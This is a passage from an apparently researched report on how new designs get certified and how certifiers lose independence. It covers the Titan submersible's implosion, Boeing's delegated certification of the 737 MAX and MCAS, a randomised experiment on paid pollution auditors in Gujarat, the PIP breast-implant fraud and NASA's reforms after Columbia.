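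OSHA's emails show that the case moved slowly. In late August, almost seven months after the complaint, the investigator wrote to Lochridge: "I have not started actively investigating your complaint." Older cases came first. In October the investigator asked for a transcript of the meeting at which Lochridge had lost his job. Lochridge and OceanGate settled the following month. The company ended its lawsuit and Lochridge dropped his complaint. OSHA closed the case on 13 December.

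The U.S. Coast Guard called this a missed opportunity and blamed both OSHA's delay and poor coordination between the two agencies. It thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up its Titanic expeditions. Lochridge also testified that an OSHA investigation could have prevented the deaths, as the Manila Bulletin's *A key employee says the Titan sub tragedy could have been prevented* (2024) reported.

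They may be right, but OSHA was investigating whether OceanGate had punished an employee, not assessing the hull. If Lochridge had won, he could have received money or his job back, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Seaman's Protection Act (SPA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*. The Coast Guard was better placed to ask whether the Titan was safe, and it had known of the complaint for five years when the submersible imploded.

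### What a carbon fibre hull would have had to pass

A classification society certifies a vessel that meets its rules, and its surveyors keep checking the vessel afterwards. The owner has to report damage, repairs and modifications that may affect the certificate, which the society can withdraw.

These societies do not generally approve carbon fibre for the pressure hull of a submersible, but some have rules for alternative materials under which a builder can apply. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada sets out the evidence that engineers would need for such a hull. OceanGate had little of it for the second one:

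| Evidence needed | What OceanGate had |
|---|---|
| Tests of the material's actual strength, including samples from the finished hull | Calculations from theoretical values. A contractor recommended tests, but there is no record of them |
| Hundreds or even thousands of pressure cycles on full-scale models, with nobody inside | Four tests in a pressure tank, simulating depths of 3,850 to 4,200 metres |
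| A check for manufacturing defects | No scan of the finished hull |
| Regular inspections, if necessary by taking the vessel apart | No thorough inspection even after a loud bang in July 2022 |

After the tank tests, OceanGate made 11 dives off Washington state in April and May 2021, all with people aboard and none deeper than 170 metres. It then moved the Titan to Newfoundland for the Titanic expeditions. An international standard for submersibles calls for a test at 1.25 times the greatest working pressure. For the Titanic's depth, that means simulating a depth of about 4,750 metres, well beyond OceanGate's deepest test.

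OceanGate had reason to be careful about how it made the new hull. In 2020 it tested two one-third-scale models, and they failed at 3,000 and 3,300 metres, short of the Titanic's depth. OceanGate and its contractor blamed waviness in the layers of carbon fibre. The firm making the full-size cylinder insisted on curing it in five stages to reduce the waviness, and paid the extra cost itself when OceanGate objected. OceanGate did not build a model to test this method. Some layers still came out wavy, and its staff ground the raised areas flat, cutting through some of the fibres.

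Canadian investigators later tested a piece trimmed from the end of this cylinder. OceanGate had originally aimed for a safety factor of 2.25, meaning the hull could bear 2.25 times its working load, but later settled for 1.25. The sample reached only 1.11 around the cylinder's circumference. That was enough to survive a dive, but each dive could leave some damage.

The investigators also estimated how much of the hull's life had been used in 24 earlier dives and tests. A flawless cylinder of the same design would have used less than 0.00001 per cent. Using the weakest sample from a second trimmed piece, they estimated more than 82 per cent, though results from the strongest sample suggested that the hull should have survived. They concluded that the weaker material, together with possible defects from manufacturing, use, storage and transport, probably led to the implosion. A certifier who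 insisted on testing the finished material would have had a good chance of noticing that it was weaker than the design assumed.

### Why OceanGate declined classification

OceanGate explained its reasons in a February 2019 blog post, "Why Isn't Titan Classed?" The company agreed that classification helps ensure that vessels meet accepted standards, but said that approval of a new design could take years because there were no existing standards to apply. It wrote that having to explain every innovation to outsiders before trying it in the real world was "an anathema to rapid innovation".

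The company's argument about the rules had some merit. The American Bureau of Shipping, one of the main classification societies, has no rules specifically for carbon fibre hulls. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada knows of no other carbon fibre submersible that has carried people to the deep ocean. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's investigation, called for stronger oversight but also for "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts", according to ARY News' *Titan submersible's design a primary factor in implosion*. Carbon fibre hulls had also shown some promise, as the US Navy built an uncrewed prototype in 1988 that could reach about 6,100 metres.

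Even without rules, OceanGate could have tested the empty hull on repeated dives. It didn't need anyone's permission, and the results would have been useful to a classification society later. But the tests would have taken time and money, and the company was short of money. Unusual materials could also meet classification requirements. One submersible with an acrylic sphere for a hull, built to a classification society's requirements, can dive to 4,000 metres.

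OceanGate did want some outside endorsement. In April 2019 it invited a surveyor from Lloyd's Register, another classification society, to watch the first hull dive to 4,000 metres and sign a statement that the dive had taken place. The surveyor came, but investigators found no sign that Lloyd's Register issued the statement. Even if it had, the statement would have been little evidence that the hull was safe, since the crack was found the following month.

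### Monitoring instead of certification

When a contractor asked how the second hull would weaken over repeated dives, OceanGate answered that its two monitoring systems would detect damage as it happened.

OceanGate's first monitoring system used eight acoustic sensors, glued inside the hull, to listen for the noise carbon fibres make when they snap. A computer counted the loud noises on each dive and compared the total with yellow and red thresholds. Pilots understood that they had to abort the dive if the count reached the red threshold. The second system used 16 gauges to measure strain, the slight deformation of the hull under pressure, and staff were supposed to study the readings after each dive.

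OceanGate had never shown that the acoustic system would consistently give people enough time to escape. The company estimated that the Titan needed more than three hours to surface from near the Titanic, although the pressure would fall on the way up. The system's count of hull noises reset to zero after every dive, and it had no audible alarm. If a sensor stopped working, it recorded nothing, so the crew could not tell a failed sensor from a quiet hull. Staff could not check the sensors without dismantling the submersible.

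Seven of the Titan's 16 strain gauges were not working properly before the final dive. The others may have recorded a warning a year earlier. On 15 July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang as the submersible was surfacing. Strain in an undamaged hull should rise steadily with depth, but on a dive four days after the bang, strain at one gauge rose 98 per cent faster in the first 300 metres than over the whole dive. The difference had been only 21 per cent on a dive the previous summer. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada could not say whether the bang had caused the change, which was easy to miss for anyone looking only at the graph of the whole dive. But the monitoring system was meant to detect such changes, and OceanGate reviewed the data inconsistently.

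After that season the company left the Titan outdoors in Newfoundland through much of the winter, because it could not afford to ship it home. Water that gets into carbon fibre and freezes can damage it. Nobody took the hull apart to inspect it for damage before the 2023 season.

Shortly before the implosion, the crew sent a message that they had dropped two weights. The U.S. Coast Guard regards this as the normal way to slow a descent, but Canadian investigators point out that the submersible was still about 500 metres above the seabed, higher than OceanGate's procedures called for. The implosion destroyed the recordings from the dive, so nobody knows whether the crew had seen a warning.

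The Coast Guard lists OceanGate's excessive reliance on hull monitoring, and its failure to analyse the results properly, among the primary causes of the implosion. Even a perfect monitoring system could only have alerted a pilot that the hull was breaking. OceanGate needed to know beforehand how many dives the hull could take, which is what a certifier would assess.

### Rush's position in the company

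Rush had been chief executive since OceanGate's founding in 2009. He had a degree in aerospace engineering. He guided the Titan's design, oversaw its finances and operations, and often piloted it. The director of engineering from 2021 had a background in software and electronics, so Rush and the chief operating officer took on the mechanical engineering. When that director left in early 2023, nobody replaced him.

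None of OceanGate's eight senior posts in 2023 was specifically for safety, so Rush acted as his own safety officer, deciding both whether a risk was acceptable and how much to spend on reducing it. Each expedition had a mission director who could cancel a dive, but senior employees took turns in that role, and cancelling the last dive would have meant overruling their boss. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the company's leaders had let money problems, customers' expectations and the demands of operations take priority over the mission director's authority.

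OceanGate also had a board of directors, which was supposed to supervise Rush. Directors depend on other people to tell them what is going wrong, and the warnings tended to stop at Rush. Lochridge sent his report to Rush and other managers, and the Marine Technology Society sent its message to Rush. People who disagreed with Rush kept leaving. The director of finance and human resources resigned over safety soon after Lochridge's dismissal. OceanGate dismissed a director of engineering in 2021 after disagreements with Rush, and another employee left in 2022 after raising safety concerns. The Coast Guard concluded that the company used firings and threats of firing to discourage people from speaking up. This helps explain why the board did not restrain Rush, though directors can always ask for an outside opinion.

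Unlike NASA's managers in 1986, Rush was taking the same risk as his passengers. He seems to have believed the Titan was safe. The BBC reported that he said at the meeting with Lochridge, "I think this is one of the safest things I will ever do." The passengers had less information. OceanGate publicly acknowledged that its dives were risky, but according to the Coast Guard, Rush also presented the Titan as indestructible.

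### A vessel without a country

Under the law of the sea, a ship must be registered in a country, which then supervises it. The Titan was not registered anywhere. OceanGate approached the Bahamas in 2019, learned that the submersible would have to be certified by a classification society, and did not pursue registration there.

From 2021 the Titan operated out of St John's, Newfoundland. Canada does not register foreign-owned vessels, and the Titanic lies outside Canadian waters. In 2005 the Canadian regulator, Transport Canada, had adopted a policy that required passenger submersibles to be classed, but only on domestic voyages. The policy was not on its website, and few of its staff knew about it. Officials knew about the Titan but treated it as cargo on the Canadian ship that carried or towed it. In 2021 they concluded that its dives were outside their jurisdiction. They never checked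 whether it was registered, and similar gaps leave many Canadian fishing boats and tugs without oversight.

The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has had guidelines for passenger submersibles since 2001. They recommend that a submersible meet either a classification society's requirements or the standards of the country where it is registered. But the guidelines are binding only where a country has written them into its own law.

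The U.S. Coast Guard accuses OceanGate of escaping oversight by deliberately creating and exploiting confusion about the rules, and by using intimidation and exemptions meant for scientific work. OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists", although they paid up to $250,000 each. The Coast Guard also counts weak regulations among the contributing causes.

### What the investigators recommended

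The Coast Guard's investigators made 17 recommendations (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). They want an industry working group, wider federal requirements and better communication with OSHA (The Maritime Executive, *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*). They also want the International Maritime Organization to help regulate passenger submersibles in international waters. In August 2025, the head of the Coast Guard had not yet decided which recommendations to adopt (The Scuba News, *OceanGate's Failures Led to Titan Tragedy, Says U.S. Coast Guard Report*, 2025). One has led to discussions on guidance for notifying rescue services before a dive, and an international working group was still working on the guidance in May 2026.

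The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate American investigator, asked the Coast Guard to commission an expert study of submersibles and base new regulations on it, Good Morning America reported. The board also wants the 2001 international guidelines to become mandatory, according to Napier-Sewell (2026).

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada made six recommendations. Two are for Transport Canada to assess the risk posed by vessels that are not currently inspected, one covering Canadian vessels that need no certificate and the other covering unregistered vessels. The third is for the department to collect information from other government departments, several of which had dealt with OceanGate. The fourth is for it to press for binding international rules, and the fifth is for a plan to coordinate safety when several groups work on one ship. The sixth would require every crewed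 submersible that operates in Canadian waters or with a Canadian support ship to follow the 2001 guidelines. That rule would have applied to the Titan even at the wreck of the Titanic, because the submersible's support ships were Canadian.

Transport Canada issued a bulletin on passenger submersibles in April 2026. It draws on standards that already existed when the Titan was diving and adds a requirement to report dives. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada welcomed it as a step in the right direction, but pointed out that such bulletins are not enforceable.

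## How is a new design certified, and when does the certifier lose its independence?

OceanGate kept the Titan away from certifiers, but Boeing submitted its 737 MAX airliner to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, which certified it in March 2017 after five years of work. Two of the planes later crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing employees had done much of the certifying on the FAA's behalf. A certifier can also lose its independence because the builder pays it, as happened with pollution auditors in India. The certifier of French breast implants examined the factory's procedures while the factory secretly used the wrong material.

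### How an airliner gets its type certificate

A type certificate is the regulator's approval of a design. When a manufacturer applies for one, it and the FAA first settle the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. According to its *AC 20-166* (2010), the FAA records this list in an issue paper, a type of document it also uses to work out how to handle unusual features. Most of the rules come from a published code for large aircraft, normally the version in force on the date of application, so the manufacturer knows what to aim for during the years of design.

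The manufacturer then proposes how to show that the design meets each rule, by calculation, ground test or flight test, and the FAA decides which results its own staff will review. The manufacturer does its own test flights first. The FAA then issues a type inspection authorisation, which allows FAA pilots to start the official flight tests.

Under the federal regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the FAA must find before approving a design that it meets the applicable requirements, or that other factors compensate for any requirement it doesn't meet and provide an equivalent level of safety. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, so in principle it can refuse a design that meets every applicable requirement. Each plane built then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

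The manufacturer carries the burden of proof throughout. GAMA's *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification*, from the trade association for makers of smaller aircraft, gives applicants "full responsibility" for complying with the rules. The FAA decides whether they have shown compliance.

A manufacturer that changes an existing design can ask for an amended certificate instead of a new one. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA then concentrates on what has changed and can excuse the manufacturer from a newer rule that would be impractical to meet. It let Boeing leave out a modern crew alerting system, which tells pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. Such systems have been common in new designs since 1982. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development &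 Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, suggests that a modern alerting system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

### Special conditions and the 787's batteries

If the existing rules do not fit a new feature, the FAA can write special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design only and must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. For classes of unusual aircraft, such as airships, the FAA can apply suitable parts of the rules for other types or accept different criteria that provide equal safety, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

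In 2007 the FAA set nine special conditions for the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner, because they are lighter than the older kind but more likely to catch fire. The conditions dealt with containing or venting hazardous material. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 later said that certifying the whole plane had taken 200,000 hours. The 787 entered service in 2011. In January 2013, batteries burned or smoked on two 787s within a few weeks. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded all the 787s.

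An FAA engineer had seen the danger during certification and proposed putting the batteries in a steel container. Michael Collins, a retired FAA engineer, told Congress that FAA managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's delegated certifiers. They decided that the batteries met the special conditions without a container. After the fires, the FAA required a steel container vented outside the plane.

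The special conditions had filled the gap in the rules, but someone still had to judge whether an unfamiliar battery met them. The FAA let Boeing employees make that judgement, even though one of its own engineers disagreed with this decision.

### Technology qualification

Classification societies have a more general procedure for equipment that existing rules do not fully cover. *Technology qualification*, by the Norwegian society DNV, describes it as a way to certify new technology where standards are incomplete. DNV has qualified more than 120 technologies, from safety valves in oil wells to tidal power systems.

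Suppose a company has designed an underwater valve with an ordinary steel body and a seal made from a new polymer. The steps, as DNV's *Technology qualification for energy* and a DNV flyer set them out, would go roughly like this:

1. State what the valve must do, at what depth and for how long.
2. Separate the new parts from the proven ones. The steel body needs only the usual checks, so attention moves to the seal.
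3. List the ways the seal could fail, such as swelling, cracking in the cold or wearing out, and rank them by risk.
4. Change the design if one of these risks is too high, and go through the list again.
5. Plan tests and analyses for the failures that remain, carry them out, and compare the results with the first step.

Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Notes for Technology Qualification* defines technology qualification as providing evidence and arguments that a technology will work reliably within specific limits "with an acceptable level of confidence". This is close to a safety case, and it is what OceanGate needed when the company complained that no standard existed for the Titan's hull.

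The FAA writes its own special conditions, and a manufacturer cannot sell the plane without meeting them. Technology qualification leaves more to the client. According to the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, a supplier can run the whole process itself, hire DNV staff to manage it, or ask DNV to act as a third party. DNV (2015) explains that its role depends on the service the client requests. A buyer who is told that a valve has been through "technology qualification" should therefore ask who qualified it. DNV (2019) says that the procedure should make a new technology more likely to reach the market. That is a reasonable benefit to offer a client, but it gives the certifier a reason to want the technology to pass.

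### Boeing's delegated certifiers

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to private individuals and companies. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, and an FAA contact supervised each engineer's work. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, fully in place by 2009, which gave the authority to the company itself. A company with enough experience could choose and manage the employees who used that authority.

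Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, whom it called authorised representatives. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and supervised their work. They also dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers, partly so that the specialists would not receive too many enquiries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the earlier representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, a check the engineer believed was missing from the newer system.

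The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. An international review team that the FAA commissioned after the crashes counted only two technical staff for each type of Boeing airliner and doubted that this was enough.

Delegation was meant for familiar, low-risk work, so that the FAA could concentrate on new or critical features. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks. These included safety documents for a new piece of flight control software, which the FAA had at first kept.

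Boeing surveyed its representatives that year. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The former head of the MAX programme and its former chief project engineer told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different place, and in some conditions they made the nose tend to rise. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

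At first Boeing intended MCAS only for extreme manoeuvres at high speed. It would act only if both the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the acceleration were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. But in flight tests the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign so that MCAS would act in those conditions too.

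A stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so it has to move further. Dominic Gates of the Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the limit on how far MCAS could move it had risen to 2.5 degrees, about half its full range in that direction, while the safety analysis given to the FAA still listed 0.6 degrees. Boeing also dropped the acceleration condition for activating MCAS, which left the system dependent on a single angle-of-attack sensor although the plane had two. If a pilot corrected the movement, MCAS could repeat it. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed.

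On the Lion Air flight that crashed, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times. The plane had the same fault the day before, and that day's crew survived because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the stabiliser. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, and some of the documents it supplied described the function as new. But at a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees had agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan.

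Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required pilots to train for it in a simulator. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

The FAA never received the results of a simulator test from November 2012. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated at the wrong time, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. Boeing told the committee that no rule had required it to share those documents.

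Only some people at the FAA knew about the 2016 redesign. FAA test pilots knew because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other FAA offices. Boeing did not notify the FAA office that oversaw its representatives. A few hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA's pilot training office for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. That office did not know about the redesign, and it agreed.

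It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign at the time. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training office. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud the following year.

### The engineers who asked about MCAS

Several people at Boeing noticed the faults in MCAS, but their warnings mostly took the form of questions, and colleagues answered them.

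In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the plane because MCAS kept activating, someone on the certification side asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. The answer was no, except that a pilot fighting MCAS might gradually end up with the plane badly out of trim, which later happened in both crashes.

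Boeing decided that MCAS had not really violated any requirement and made minor adjustments. Nobody passed these concerns to the FAA, and no rule required them to. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had taken place. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers.

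Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol had told NASA not to launch. As far as the published emails show, the engineers who asked about MCAS made no such objection. A confident but wrong answer ended the discussion, and a formal right to object would not have helped anyone who believed that answer.

Other employees were more direct. In 2013 an engineer asked for a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one, as on the 787. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the MAX factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". When they met, Pierson told him that the military would stop production over problems like these. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation.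 Boeing continued to speed up production. Pierson was worried about rushed work in the factory rather than the design of MCAS, so the crashes alone don't show that he was right.

### Objections inside the FAA

The most determined objection to the MAX came from FAA staff and concerned the cable that moves the rudder, not MCAS. In 1989 a DC-10's tail engine broke apart in flight, and the fragments cut the hydraulic lines that moved the control surfaces. The plane crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. FAA rules require manufacturers to minimise the danger from such fragments, and in 1997 the agency had warned Boeing that fitting new engines to the 737 would mean re-examining the rudder controls.

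The MAX had new engines, but in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to comply without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree, which led to a formal safety review. A board of four appointed a panel of engineers and managers to examine the question. In January 2017 the panel decided that the managers' proposal fell below the minimum level of safety, and the board agreed. The responsible manager replied that everyone had followed the rules and procedures, and the FAA certified the plane in March.

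The committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended against the decision, including 13 technical experts. The FAA had a good procedure for disagreement, with a right to refuse and a review by experts, but the final decision was still made by a manager who did not have to answer the technical argument. Neither crash involved the rudder cable, but the specialists may still have been right, because engines rarely break apart and a weak design can go decades without causing an accident.

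In February 2017, unions representing FAA staff also warned that the agency planned to cut its engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent and rely more on later audits, which they thought were unlikely to find unsafe features. The unions had an interest in keeping the work inside the FAA, but their argument also applies to MCAS, which went into service before anyone at the FAA had reviewed the final version as a whole.

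After the crashes, the FAA surveyed its aviation safety staff. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to turning up at "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Of the respondents in the certification branch, 56 per cent thought outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of all safety staff replied, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

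### The 2020 law and what Boeing has regained

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- The FAA, not the company, has the final say on who may act as a representative at a maker of large airliners.
- Representatives can speak to FAA specialists directly, and managers who interfere with their work face civil penalties.
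- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can alter the plane's flight path without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave.

Most of these rules address something that went wrong with MCAS. The third would have covered the software itself, and the fourth the assumption that pilots would react in four seconds.

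The law also set up an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that the company had reorganised the management of its representatives and made interference less likely. Retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs. The law could reduce this weakness but not remove it, because the representatives remain Boeing employees.

The FAA took away Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for individual planes, in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787, but never withdrew its delegated authority altogether. These certificates are separate from the approval of the design. Boeing had delivered about 200 MAXs with a warning light that did not work, although it was part of the approved design. The light was meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. An authorised representative had accepted a plan to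 delay the repair until 2020.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. From 29 September it let the company issue some airworthiness certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare the planes its own inspectors pass with those Boeing passes.

### When the builder pays the certifier

A manufacturer can also choose and pay an outside certifier, which is how classification societies and financial auditors usually work. The certifier then has a reason to please the client. The effect of this incentive is hard to measure because nobody normally knows what an honest inspection would have found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found a way to measure it in the Indian state of Gujarat, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

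Since 1996 the most polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar them for false reports. But factories were paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when an honest one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

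The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the measurements without warning, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen but not where.
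- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the study, the researchers also back-checked a sample of those plants to check how accurate both groups of auditors were.

In the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The back-checks put the figure at 59 per cent. Auditors had a habit of reporting values slightly below the limit, which attract less attention than very clean ones:

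| Share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, though the table shows that some remained.

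Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that weren't paying them. So the improvement came from changing the firms' incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The new system also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

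The number of plants that met the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions produced by honest reporting came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

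Duflo and colleagues cannot tell which part of the new system produced its effects, because they introduced the parts as a package. They suspect that the parts depend on each other. For example, without back-checks, an auditor could accept the central payment and still take a bribe. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own, but that comparison was not randomised.

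The experiment is unusually good evidence about paid certifiers, but it concerned smoke and waste water, which a second engineer can measure again ten days later with the same equipment. A new submersible or airliner is harder to back-check because there may be no number to measure again, only a judgement about whether an untried design is safe. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of firms, while only a handful of organisations in the world could certify a carbon fibre hull.

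### When the certifier checks the wrong thing

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants used in dozens of countries. For years it filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's manufacturing from 1997 until the fraud came out in 2010.

European law at the time left the approval of medical devices to private certifiers, which manufacturers chose and paid. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's design file and its quality system, meaning the written procedures for buying materials, making implants and testing them. This approach assumes that the implants will be good if the design is good and the factory follows its procedures. It saves the certifier from testing every product, but it fails if the factory shows inspectors one set of procedures and follows another.

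According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had any implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered employees to hide the truth from the inspectors. A German woman who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that inspecting delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

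After surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, French regulators inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved gel. By then more than 300,000 women had the implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

Courts have disagreed about how much TÜV Rheinland should have done. The company said that PIP had deceived it too and that it had met its legal obligations. In 2017 the Court of Justice agreed that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A European regulation adopted in 2017 now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

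PIP did not own TÜV Rheinland or employ its inspectors, but the inspectors saw only what PIP chose to show them. An outside certifier in that position is hardly more independent than an employee. The Gujarat back-checks avoided this problem because the engineers arrived unannounced and took their own samples.

### The case for delegation

The FAA's defenders point to how safe flying has become. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death while operating more than 10 million flights a year. Delegation was widespread in this period, and in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft. A committee appointed by the Department of Transportation after the MAX crashes concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective.

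The record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for delegation than it seems. It covers US airlines, so it leaves out the 346 people who died on Indonesian and Ethiopian planes, whose design the FAA had certified. The acting head of the FAA was still quoting the figure in May 2019, two months after the second crash. Better pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the record, and most of the planes in service during those years were designed before companies began managing their own representatives. Boeing developed both the 787 and the 737 MAX under the newer system, and the FAA had to ground both, but two designs are too few to prove that the newer system is worse.

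The argument from expertise is stronger. A regulator cannot easily hire enough people who understand each new system, and the people who do usually work for the manufacturer. People inside Boeing asked the questions that could have prevented the MAX crashes. FAA test pilots also knew about the redesign and did not raise the alarm, so returning every task to the FAA would not have guaranteed a better result. FAA managers overruled their own engineers on both the rudder cable and the 787's batteries.

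But this argument supports using the manufacturer's engineers without justifying letting the manufacturer manage them. Under the older system, representatives were often company employees too, but they reported to someone at the FAA. In February 2016, a year before certification, a Boeing representative wrote in an email to colleagues at the company that "there is no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

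## What arrangements stop managers from overriding a safety objection?

In the dispute over the 737 MAX's rudder cable, the FAA's specialists could refuse to approve the design and were entitled to a hearing. They won the hearing, but a manager approved the design anyway. NASA, the US Navy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the European Union have each written rules that make an objection harder to override.

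### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had knocked a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered through it during re-entry. Engineers who had seen film of the impact asked for the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had broken off on earlier flights without disaster, and the managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

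NASA's safety staff depended almost from the beginning on the programmes they monitored. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that in the early 1960s the human space flight programme funded the agency's Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts.

The Board wanted an independent technical authority for the shuttle. According to the recommendations published by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant waivers from technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly. These powers would have mattered before the Challenger accident, when the manager of the boosters waived a launch constraint six times and his staff stopped classifying O-ring damage as an anomaly.

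NASA's arrangement was milder but covered all its programmes. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard centre, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) describe the first plan, in which named engineers would hold warrants and stay outside the projects' authority and funding. NASA later adopted a system closer to Goddard's existing one, with separate chains of command for project management, engineering and safety.

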